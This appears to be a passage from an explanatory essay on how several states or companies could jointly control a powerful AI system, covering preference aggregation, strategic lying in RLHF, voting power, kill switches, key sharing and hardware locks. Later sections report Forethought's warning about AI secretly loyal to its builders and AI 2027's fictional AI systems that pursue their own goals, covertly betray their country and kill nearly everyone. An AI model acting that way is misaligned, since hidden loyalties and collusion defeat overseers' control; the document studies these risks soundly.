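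The parties could add a separate fine for inaccurate probabilities. Suppose Alice pays 20 times the squared gap between her stated probability of red and the result, counting red as 1 and green as 0. If she is honest, she expects to pay 1.8, which leaves her 25.2. The useful lie with the smallest expected fine is to state just under 55%. She would then expect to pay about 4.2, which leaves about 24.8, so honesty is now slightly better for her as long as Bob is honest. But if the cake is green, an honest Alice gets no cake and also pays 16.2. If the fine goes to Bob, he expects to receive 14.6 although she expects to pay only 1.8, so the fine is another bet between them. Such a scoring rule also works only for events that the system will observe, and it can't test a stated utility.

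**Side payments** can make people honest about how much they want something. Suppose Alice values the robot's free hour at $10 and Bob values it at $8. Under the standard scheme, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, Alice gets the hour and pays $8, which is what Bob loses by not getting it. She can't gain by overstating her value. If the hour were worth only $6 to her, for example, overstating could leave her paying $8 for it. But the money has to go to an outsider, because if Bob received it, he would claim that the hour was worth $9.90 to him to raise the payment. The scheme also assumes that a dollar means about the same to everyone, which is doubtful when one party is much richer. Some states may also refuse to sell influence at any price.

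**Audits** work better for some claims than for others. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, distinguishes verification, which limits the claims that someone can substantiate, from monitoring, which produces evidence about behaviour. The agent with private goals and beliefs in Tian's model is an AI system, but the distinction also applies to the system's owners. According to earlier work that Tian draws on, a capable agent can hide an ability, but a less capable agent can't necessarily fake it. If a company says it could build a strong system alone, the other parties can ask for a demonstration. This should reveal whether the company is exaggerating its outside option, but not whether it is hiding a capability. An auditor also can't directly observe how likely a company thinks an accident is, but can check whether a company that claims a 1%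 risk buys insurance as if it believed that.

If the parties share evidence before signing, they have fewer disagreements to lie about, but a party can still withhold test results that hurt its case. Critch suggests that Alice could give Bob some of her weight in exchange for his information. In one version, each party states its belief as a function of the other's, and the system looks for a pair of beliefs that fits both statements. There may be many such pairs. For example, if each party will adopt whatever the other believes, any shared belief fits. MIRI acknowledged in 2017 that it was unclear how to carry out such trades in practice.

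### Putting utilities on one scale

The rule multiplies each party's utility by its weight, so a party that triples all its utilities in effect triples its weight. If Alice and Bob agree about the cake's colour and have equal weights, the robot should split the cake. But suppose Alice reports utilities of 0, 60 and 90 for none, half and all of the cake, instead of 0, 20 and 30. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.5 × 90 = 45, and splitting it scores 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40, so she gets all of it. When they disagree about the colour, she has to exaggerate more. Multiplying her utilities by more than 4.5 gets her half of a green cake, and by more than 18 gets her the whole cake whatever its colour.

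If a party lies about the scale of her utilities, her behaviour won't expose the lie, because rescaling them changes none of her choices. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) makes this objection to any system that adds up rewards it has inferred from behaviour.

Converting everyone's numbers to a standard scale still lets people gain by lying. If each person's utilities for the three outcomes must add up to 1, an honest Alice reports 0.6 for the whole cake, 0.4 for half and 0 for none. But she can claim that half a cake is worthless and report 1, 0 and 0. If Bob is honest, giving her everything then scores 1 in total, against 0.4 for the split and 0.6 for giving Bob everything, so she gets the cake. If Bob makes the same false claim, giving everything to Alice ties with giving everything to Bob. The robot might then toss a coin for the whole cake, which is worth an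 average of 15 to each of them, compared with 20 from the split.

Setting each party's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1 prevents Alice from gaining by this lie. But it also treats a party that hardly cares about the system's choices like one whose survival depends on them. And if a party truthfully reports one catastrophic outcome, very little of its scale is left for ordinary decisions.

Alamdari and colleagues use rankings instead. They represent each policy as a point in a geometric shape, with coordinates that record how often the system would take each action in each situation. A policy's rank for a party is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies the party likes less, so it stays the same if the party doubles all its scores. They adapt several voting rules to these ranks. Under one of them, 60% of the parties can together block a policy if they all prefer at least roughly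 40% of the available policies to it. Rankings remove the effect of scale, but they also leave out how strongly each party prefers one policy to another, and they don't by themselves stop parties from lying about their order.

### Learning preferences by watching people

Even honest people would struggle to write down their utilities, so a real system would probably have to learn them. In an *assistance game*, a robot helps one person without knowing exactly what that person wants, and learns by watching them. Since both benefit from the same outcomes, the person has a reason to teach it well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) extends the game to several people who want different things. The robot tries to maximise their total payoff, so each person may have a reason to mislead it.

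Suppose the robot imitates the average of what Alice and Bob demonstrate. Alice wants it to spend 60% of its time in the garden, and Bob demonstrates 20%. If Alice demonstrates 60%, the robot will spend 40% of its time there, but if she exaggerates and demonstrates 100%, it will spend the 60% she wanted. In a follow-up under the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that people can quickly work out such exaggerations even in more complicated tasks, so the difficulty of the calculation does little to prevent them. They compare the problem to Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist comments, partly by giving it extreme examples.

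The proposed remedy is to have people demonstrate their preferences through work that matters to them. If Alice has to spend the week in the garden to exaggerate her preference, she loses time she would rather have spent elsewhere. In a vote between three options by three people, lying could be advantageous for one-third of the possible preferences when the demonstration had no consequences. The share fell to one-ninth when people cared as much about their own work as about the robot's. When people care enough about their own work, honesty becomes the best choice under every rule.

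The earlier paper also describes a way to learn more than each person's favourite action. The robot hands control to one person at a time but carries out an action only if that person hasn't chosen it before, so people then reveal their second and third choices.

These methods suit a household robot better than a very powerful system. Two states can't show such a system how they want it to act by doing the same work themselves, and whatever they can do will matter little compared with what the system does later.

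### Learning preferences from comparisons

Developers of language models mostly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Annotators choose the better of two responses, and the developer fits a single reward score to all their choices, then trains the model to produce high-scoring responses. When the annotators want different things, fitting that score amounts to a vote.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with unlimited data and no restrictions on the score, this vote is the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. A response's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. Suppose three people rank the responses A, B, C and two people rank them B, C, A. Three of the five prefer A to each alternative, so A scores 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100%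 against C, an average of 70%, so B wins even though most people prefer A.

Without C, A would have won by 60% to 40%. C might be a slightly worse paraphrase of B, so whoever supplies the responses can influence the result by adding near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others, but someone has to decide which responses count as similar.

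In practice, the score has to follow a formula that also works for new responses, and this causes a more basic failure. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that standard methods can then violate Pareto optimality by ranking a response above one that every annotator prefers. The algorithm in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) produces fewer of these violations than the standard method but doesn't eliminate them.

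Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far preference training can fall short of the best possible average utility. The shortfall depends on β, which measures how consistently people choose the response they prefer. At β = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first about 99% of the time. At that β, if each person makes only one comparison, then for every training method there is some population in which it achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average.

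For large β, RLHF's worst-case loss is at least about twice the lowest that any method can guarantee. If training must also keep the model close to its original behaviour, as is usual, RLHF's worst-case loss can grow exponentially with β or even have no limit. Nash learning from human feedback instead selects the policy that does best in head-to-head comparisons against its strongest competing policy, and it achieves the best possible guarantee in both settings. These are worst cases, so typical losses may be much smaller.

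Some loss is unavoidable because one comparison doesn't show how strongly a person feels. If half of the annotators choose each response, they might all be indifferent, or they might be split into two groups with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart under mild conditions. A few states or companies could each answer thousands of questions, so the system could learn a separate reward for each of them. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) takes this approach and treats how to combine the rewards as a separate, normative choice. The parties could then combine them using the weights they had bargained for.

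Asking the parties more questions doesn't help if their answers are false. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one dishonest annotator can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad, for instance by pretending to care about a feature that nobody cares about. It also proves that a method that always makes honesty the best strategy for each of *k* annotators can achieve as little as 1/*k* of the highest possible total welfare, so with five companies it could achieve only a fifth.

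One proposal is to take the median of the annotators' estimated preferences, since an extreme report moves a median no further than a moderate one on the same side. Under some further assumptions, annotators gain very little by lying, and the result approaches the best total welfare as the number of annotators and the amount of data increase. The guarantee is weak when the only annotators are two states, because part of the possible error shrinks only as more annotators take part.

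*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes what all methods that give no party a reason to lie have in common when utilities are weighted sums of known features. Each party in effect gets its favourite from a menu of possible system behaviours, and the menu depends only on the other parties' reports. One such method holds a separate vote on each decision and counts only which option each party prefers, so nobody gains by exaggerating. Another picks one party at random and follows its wishes.

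Most of this research covers parties with different tastes who agree about how the world works:

| Work | Can beliefs about the world differ? | Does it allow for lying? |
|---|---|---|
| Critch | Yes | No |
| Bahel and Sprumont | Yes | Yes |
| Fickinger and colleagues, both papers | No | Yes |
| Alamdari and colleagues | No | No |
| Gölz and colleagues | No | No |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | No | Yes |
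| Wojtowicz and colleagues | No | Yes |

Bahel and Sprumont allow for both beliefs and preferences, but they study a single choice of plan, not a system that acts repeatedly and affects what it observes next. Alamdari and colleagues say that a party's reward may include its subjective beliefs, but all the parties in their model agree on what each action leads to.

Treating beliefs as preferences can cause lasting mistakes. The company opposed expanding the shared system into a new service only because it thought an accident was more likely than its partner did. A system that learned only from the company's choices would record a dislike of expansion. If later evidence convinced the company that the risk was only 1%, it would support expansion, but the learned reward would still count against expanding until somebody asked the company again.

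### The pieces missing in 2017

Critch left six problems open in 2017 and considered the easiest two to be respecting each party's outside option and reaching an exact pair of expected utilities. In theory, a bargaining solution with a lottery can now do both. Critch had suggested a different method, changing the parties' utilities very slightly so that the edge of the set of possible outcomes curves. Each choice of weights would then select a single outcome.

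Trade in information came third and imperfectly known goals fourth. Critch wanted the system to learn the parties' utilities and probably their priors. Later researchers have made far more progress with utilities. An annotator's choice between two responses shows which one they prefer, but the Pareto-optimal rule also requires the probability each party assigns to every possible observation. Honesty was fifth, and later theorems mostly establish what must be given up to get an honest system.

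Critch thought the hardest problem was that the system and its owners are part of the world they reason about. His theorem treats the machine as separate from its surroundings, but other people may be able to copy or simulate a real system. Someone with a copy could test thousands of threats on it and make only the ones that work. Critch warned that the parties might unknowingly choose a policy that is vulnerable to such extortion. When he wrote, nobody had proved an equivalent of the step-by-step calculation behind his theorem for a machine that is part of the world it reasons about. The later work by DiGiovanni and colleagues on programs that read one another's code covers part of the problem.

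The owners can also change what the system observes. In the power-grid example, the first company gains influence whenever demand is high. Suppose it runs its own factories harder and turns ten ordinary days into high-demand days. Each of those days multiplies its odds of control by 1.2 instead of 0.8, so after ten days its odds are about 58 times what they would have been. A scoring rule would also reward the company for this, even though its forecasts haven't improved. To discount those days, the system would have to predict how the company behaves under the rule the system follows, and Critch's theorem doesn't show how to do that.

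## Votes, vetoes and keys that hold the parties to the agreement

Critch's theorem assumes that the parties keep to the plan they signed and have no power of their own once the system is running. In the model, no party can cut off the electricity after losing a bet or seize the machine after winning one.

In the FrozenLake simulation, the losing party's interest in the agreement collapsed in a single move, and Fearon listed the inability to make binding promises among the reasons why states fight. Real owners could write an agreement that nobody will want to leave, or they could make leaving harder. They will probably have to do some of both.

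### Agreements that survive a right to leave

Since the 1980s, economists have studied agreements that nobody can enforce. Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, considered a worker and a firm who can each walk away whenever wages elsewhere suit them better. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, considered two people with unsteady incomes who insure each other, although either can stop paying after a good year. The best possible agreement has much the same form in both cases. The shares stay fixed until one party would rather leave. That party's share then rises just enough to make staying as good as leaving, and the new shares hold until someone would again rather leave.

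A right to leave can prevent an agreement, as the cake bet shows. Suppose the robot again gives the whole cake, with probability *q*, to whoever was right about its colour, and otherwise splits it. But the loser can now leave with 10 as soon as both people have seen the colour. A loser who stays expects 20 − 20*q*, so *q* can be at most 1/2 if the loser is to stay. Each person then expects at most 20 + 7/2 = 23.5 at the start, so they won't sign if each could get 24 alone.

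Alice and Bob needed a *q* of 4/7, which leaves the loser with about 8.6. So if leaving were worth 8.5 instead of 10, they could make a deal that both prefer to going alone. Both would therefore expect to gain from making their own exit less attractive.

The loser in this example has to decide before the robot draws the lottery whether to take the 10 and leave. If the loser could wait for the draw, anyone who drew nothing would leave with the 10, and no bet of this kind would last.

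The two power-grid companies show how the rule works over time. Suppose they divide something like money, so that each company's share equals its weight, and either can leave for something worth a 30% share. For simplicity, assume each company compares leaving only with its share that day. The second company forecasts high demand on 50% of days when the true figure is 60%, so its share typically falls from 50% to 30% in about 42 days. If it had bound itself to stay, its share would keep falling. Because it can leave, the system has to stop lowering its share at 30% and disregard further evidence against it. The first day without high demand then raises its share to about 35%.

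A real company would look further ahead. If it still trusted its forecast, it would expect to recover and might stay for a while with much less than 30%. A company whose managers had privately accepted the other forecast would not expect to recover and would leave sooner.

In both economic models, a party that breaks the agreement loses the benefits of cooperation from then on, which deters any party that cares enough about the future. This may not deter a state that can leave with a copy of a very powerful AI system, since it might never need its partners again. The winner may also be tempted to break the agreement, since a company that already has 88% of the weight could try to seize the rest.

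### What a vote is worth

A formal rule can determine the system's everyday actions, but people still have to decide whether to amend the agreement, whether somebody has broken it, and what to do after an event that every party thought impossible. They need a committee with a voting rule to make these decisions.

Suppose five parties vote on proposals of two kinds. Each party supports a useful proposal with probability 90%. Each supports an abusive one, which serves some parties at the expense of others, with probability 30%. If they decide independently, the results are:

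| Votes needed | Useful proposal fails | Abusive proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 8% | 3% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.2% |

Requiring all five votes gives every party a veto. This almost eliminates abuse but blocks two in five useful proposals, and with nine parties it would block three in five. Real committees may do worse than the results in the table. Allies vote together, so abusive proposals pass more often, and a party with a veto can refuse a useful proposal until the others give it something in return.

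A failed vote leaves things as they are, so deadlock would keep the system from gaining a new power but would also keep a malfunctioning system running. The parties could therefore let any two of the five pause the system, and require four to restart it. But two parties could then keep it off indefinitely, so a pause probably needs an expiry date.

Weighted votes are harder to judge, because a party's share of the votes can differ greatly from its power to change the result. If three parties hold 49%, 49% and 2%, and a majority decides, any two of them can win together, so the smallest party is as powerful as the others. In the council of the early European Economic Community, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes but no power to change the result. A decision needed 12 votes, and every other member had an even number, so the others could never reach exactly 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's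 vote would have mattered. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts how many combinations of the other members' votes would make a given member's vote decisive.

Parties that let the system's weights shift toward whoever predicts better should keep their votes fixed. After a year, the better forecaster of the two grid companies has more than 99.9% of the weight. If votes followed the weights, that company could amend the agreement however it pleased.

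### An international project with an American majority

Philosopher William MacAskill's research note for Forethought, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), proposes weighted voting for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, which countries set up in the 1960s to own communications satellites jointly. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and China could join later. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project.

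Each member's share of the votes equals its share of ownership. The United States gets 52%, and the other eight founders get 15% between them. The project reserves 10% for countries that stop training frontier models, whether or not they join, and sells the remaining 23% in stages. A simple majority decides ordinary questions, so the United States can decide them alone.

Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States still has a veto, because the others can't reach two-thirds of the votes without it, but any four founders can also block a decision. If other members supply whatever votes are missing, so that only the number of founders matters, the American vote is decisive in 93 of the 256 ways the other founders could vote, and each other founder's vote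 is decisive in 35 of 256. By this measure, a founder with about 2% of the votes would have more than a third as much power as the United States, which has 52%.

The draft treaty attached to the note leaves out the founders' count and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Companies may buy some of the remaining 23% of ownership, but they get no votes. If companies bought all 23%, and the project counted only ownership that carries a vote, the United States would hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, enough to make even the major decisions alone.

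Forethought accepts an American majority because the United States might not join otherwise, and relies on physical safeguards to stop the country from taking over. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and unlocking the trained model would require two-thirds of the founders. Forethought describes these details as almost certainly off-base, but they are concrete enough for a government to work out what it would be giving up.

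Kill switches are an extreme case of the single-veto problem. If any one of nine governments could use a switch alone, and each had a 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake or in anger, the system would have a 17% chance each year of being shut down.

### Control through shares in a company

Governments could also share control by investing in AI companies. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that people and states worldwide buy shares in one or more AGI companies, perhaps with a 20% limit for any single country. Courts and governments already protect property, and Bostrom thinks this may be more reliable than a new, untested institution. Powerful shareholders in many countries would have a personal reason to defend the arrangement, and a rival state could invest instead of racing to build AGI.

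The company could issue several classes of shares, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, to use Bostrom's illustrative numbers. A shareholder's voting power could then be much larger or smaller than their stake in the company. Someone who owned 0.1% of the company, all in thousand-vote shares, could outvote all the other shareholders combined if they held only one-vote shares.

The main danger is that the host government takes the company over. It could promise not to nationalise the company, and not to impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. The company could put data centres in several countries, so that those countries could seize them as a last resort if the host broke its word. Bostrom also imagines a lock that disables critical hardware when enough of the parties sign an order. But the host would keep its ordinary power to regulate, including the power to halt development on safety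 grounds, which would give it strong leverage in any dispute with foreign shareholders.

Buying votes favours the rich. Bostrom estimates that world share ownership has a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96, making it slightly more unequal than the company.

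The AI developer Anthropic has included a structure of this general kind in its plans to sell shares to the public. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the company's seven co-founders will jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the public's shares will carry the other 49.9%, so the public cannot outvote the founders on these matters. Each continuing founder has one vote in the founders' holding company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that a majority of the seven directs the special share, so four founders can decide how its votes are cast.

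A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust limits the founders' control. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board, and the founders' share helps elect the remaining directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, so it has to act through the directors it elects.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that, under Anthropic's October filing, the board will split into three groups with three-year terms once the founders' special share is gone. Companies have used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers. If someone not committed to the mission acquired the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit rules.

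Two states could divide decisions this way, for instance by letting one body choose the people who run a system and another approve changes to its goals. But they could not enforce the division the same way, because Anthropic's founders, trustees and shareholders can all go to an American court, and no court has similar authority over the United States and China.

### Computers as hostages

Without a court to enforce their agreement, the parties may have to rely on threats. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends such a deal, called Plan A, and presents a scenario in which the United States and China make it in 2029. They would make all AI research public, delay superintelligence until 2040, and enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which either country could destroy the other's AI computers but would lose its own as a result.

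The two governments would first send all AI chips to data centres that both can inspect. *Introducing Plan A*, an explanation on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that this is feasible because only a few companies design such chips and only a few factories make them. In terms of the cake example, the threat makes leaving less valuable to both sides, so they can keep an agreement they would otherwise break.

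*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, objects that the plan discusses destruction at length but says very little about how the parties would make decisions. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers how to make AI systems that keep learning on the job. American regulators want a ban, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until China gives way. The scenario's general rule is that nations ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". The review argues that governments won't put their economies at each other's mercy without knowing how they would settle disputes short of disaster. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. He or she thought that openness and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even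 without one.

This objection is strong because a shared threat can deter either government from leaving but can't help them choose among the many outcomes that both consider better than ruin. A bargaining solution or a voting rule could settle that choice if both governments accepted it beforehand. The review suggests that any rule acceptable to one would probably be unacceptable to the other.

The threat may also be less stable than nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a government would have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to judge whether a rival's AI research had become dangerous. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that nuclear forces can survive a first strike and retaliate, but exposed data centres can't. During a false alarm, each side might hurry to destroy or seize them before the other did. The plan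 would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman objects that this treats the host countries as convenient sites and ignores their governments' own interests.

### Keys and chips

Cryptography allows a milder kind of control, in which a party can use the system only if enough of the others agree. Suppose Alice, Bob and a neighbour, Carol, want any two of them to be able to unlock the robot, but none of them to do it alone. They choose the number 7 as the secret code and draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x. Alice gets the point (1, 10), Bob gets (2, 13) and Carol gets (3, 16). Any two of these points determine the line and reveal the 7, but one point doesn't, because a line through it could cross the axis at any number. Adi Shamir published this method, called secret sharing, in 1979. To require six of nine holders, the parties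 replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine. Real schemes also use a form of arithmetic in which fewer points than required reveal nothing about the code.

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, which are unrelated to the parties' weights in the decision rule. The parties could encrypt these numbers and divide the key among themselves. In Forethought's project, an American government that seized the data centres could then not decrypt the model unless five other founders helped. But if four of the nine founders lost or destroyed their shares of the key, nobody could decrypt the model again. The model also has to be decrypted to run, so whoever controls the machine at that moment may be able to copy it and keep it permanently.

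Joint signatures never require the parties to assemble a key. Each party keeps its own signing key, and the machine carries out a restricted order only after, say, six of the nine parties have signed it. The parties must then be able to trust the machine, since its owner could otherwise remove the signature check.

Designers of *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG, want to build compliance checks into the chip. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast of how superhuman AI might arrive, describes a sealed box containing an AI chip and a device that checks whether the chip's work complies with the agreed rules. Both countries would help design the boxes, watch their installation and send inspectors to look for tampering. If the device accepted new rules only with every party's signature, the parties could update their agreement without replacing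 the hardware, and no party could change it alone.

Each side would still suspect the other of hiding chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues give a reason to keep chips running under joint rules rather than switch them all off. If all other chips are off, a hidden data centre with 5% of the former computing power can still do research about 5% as fast as before, which becomes an advantage over the years. Small hidden data centres can't keep up with large ones that continue to run under joint rules.

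| Lock | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | A party that has seized the system from continuing to run it | Shutdown by mistake or as blackmail; a host that disconnects the switch first |
| Divided key | A small group from unlocking a stolen model | A conspiracy of enough holders; copying once the model is unlocked |
| Joint signatures | A party from giving a restricted order alone | Orders that seem harmless but aren't; removal of the check by the machine's owner |
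| Chips with joint rules | Forbidden work on registered chips | Work on hidden chips; tampering that inspectors miss |

The parties cannot use any of these locks to find out whom the AI is loyal to. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, warns that the people who build a system could train it to be secretly loyal to them. Such a system would follow the committee's orders until it had an opportunity to act for its builders. The report recommends that different teams control different stages of development, that several people review all the code, and that outside auditors examine the training data. It also suggests storing a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several safe places. The fingerprint would reveal any later change to the model, but not a loyalty added during training.

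*AI 2027* describes an extreme case of this failure. In both endings, the American and Chinese AI systems design a joint successor, Consensus-1, to keep the peace between the two countries, and the countries fit their data centres with chips designed for it. In one ending, both original systems have goals of their own, and the joint system later kills nearly everyone. In the other, the Chinese system has secretly made a deal that betrays China, and the chips enforce that deal along with the public treaty. The scenario is fiction and is not evidence of how likely such a betrayal is, but a party that lets its AI design the mechanisms that enforce an agreement would have the same difficulty in checking them.

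### When the committee has all the power

Votes and keys protect the members of a committee from one another, but they don't necessarily protect anyone else. Pareto-optimality has the same limitation because it counts only the parties to the agreement, so a policy can be Pareto-optimal for nine governments and terrible for the rest of the world.

*AI 2027* describes, in the more hopeful of its two endings, an Oversight Committee that controls the leading AI system. Its members are technology executives and government officials, including the American president. At first the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow development. Later it has between ten and twenty members, and all of them must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals. Every member can read the logs of every conversation with the system, so nobody can secretly ask it for help against the others.

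These rules also do some good outside the committee. Before an election, the members disagree about how the AI may help the candidates, and they settle on equal access for both major parties, partly because someone might otherwise go to the press. But the public has no vote on the committee and knows little about it. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this can't last. Once people understood how much power the committee had, they would demand it back, and the members would have to give it up or use the AI to end democracy. The authors consider both outcomes plausible. A divided committee is more likely to give way, because neither faction can turn the AI against the legislature while the other objects.

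The critical review of *AI 2040* also warned that Plan A would let governments watch almost everything people do with AI. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would make abuse of power harder than the alternatives would, because more companies in more countries would have advanced AI and the public could see how developers train it. A commenter countered that for any plan that protects outsiders, there is a similar plan without the protection, and the governments and companies in charge would do better under that one.

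The coup report recommends against a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other dangers. Several projects of similar ability can check one another's systems for hidden loyalties, but if one project is far ahead, people outside it may not know enough to do so. This is a serious objection to shared control, since the parties may want one joint system in order to end a race between separate projects. Forethought acknowledges that centralisation could reduce racing and make theft harder. If governments do centralise, the report recommends that legislators, courts and preferably allied countries oversee the project, and that no official have too much power to act alone.

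Adding committee members would give more people a say, but it would also make deadlock more likely if each member has a veto. The parties could instead give outsiders a few narrow rights. A court might be able to block unlawful orders but not issue orders itself, and legislators from every major party might see the logs without voting on ordinary decisions.

### What the United States and China have agreed so far

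The United States and China, the two countries that would matter most to such an agreement, haven't begun to build any of these mechanisms. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted an investor who asked what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

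When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, and a dispute over American limits on chip exports continued. The US treasury secretary counted the understanding on military AI among the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

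For now, the understanding depends largely on Trump and Xi, who reached it, and Trump has two years left in office. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge.
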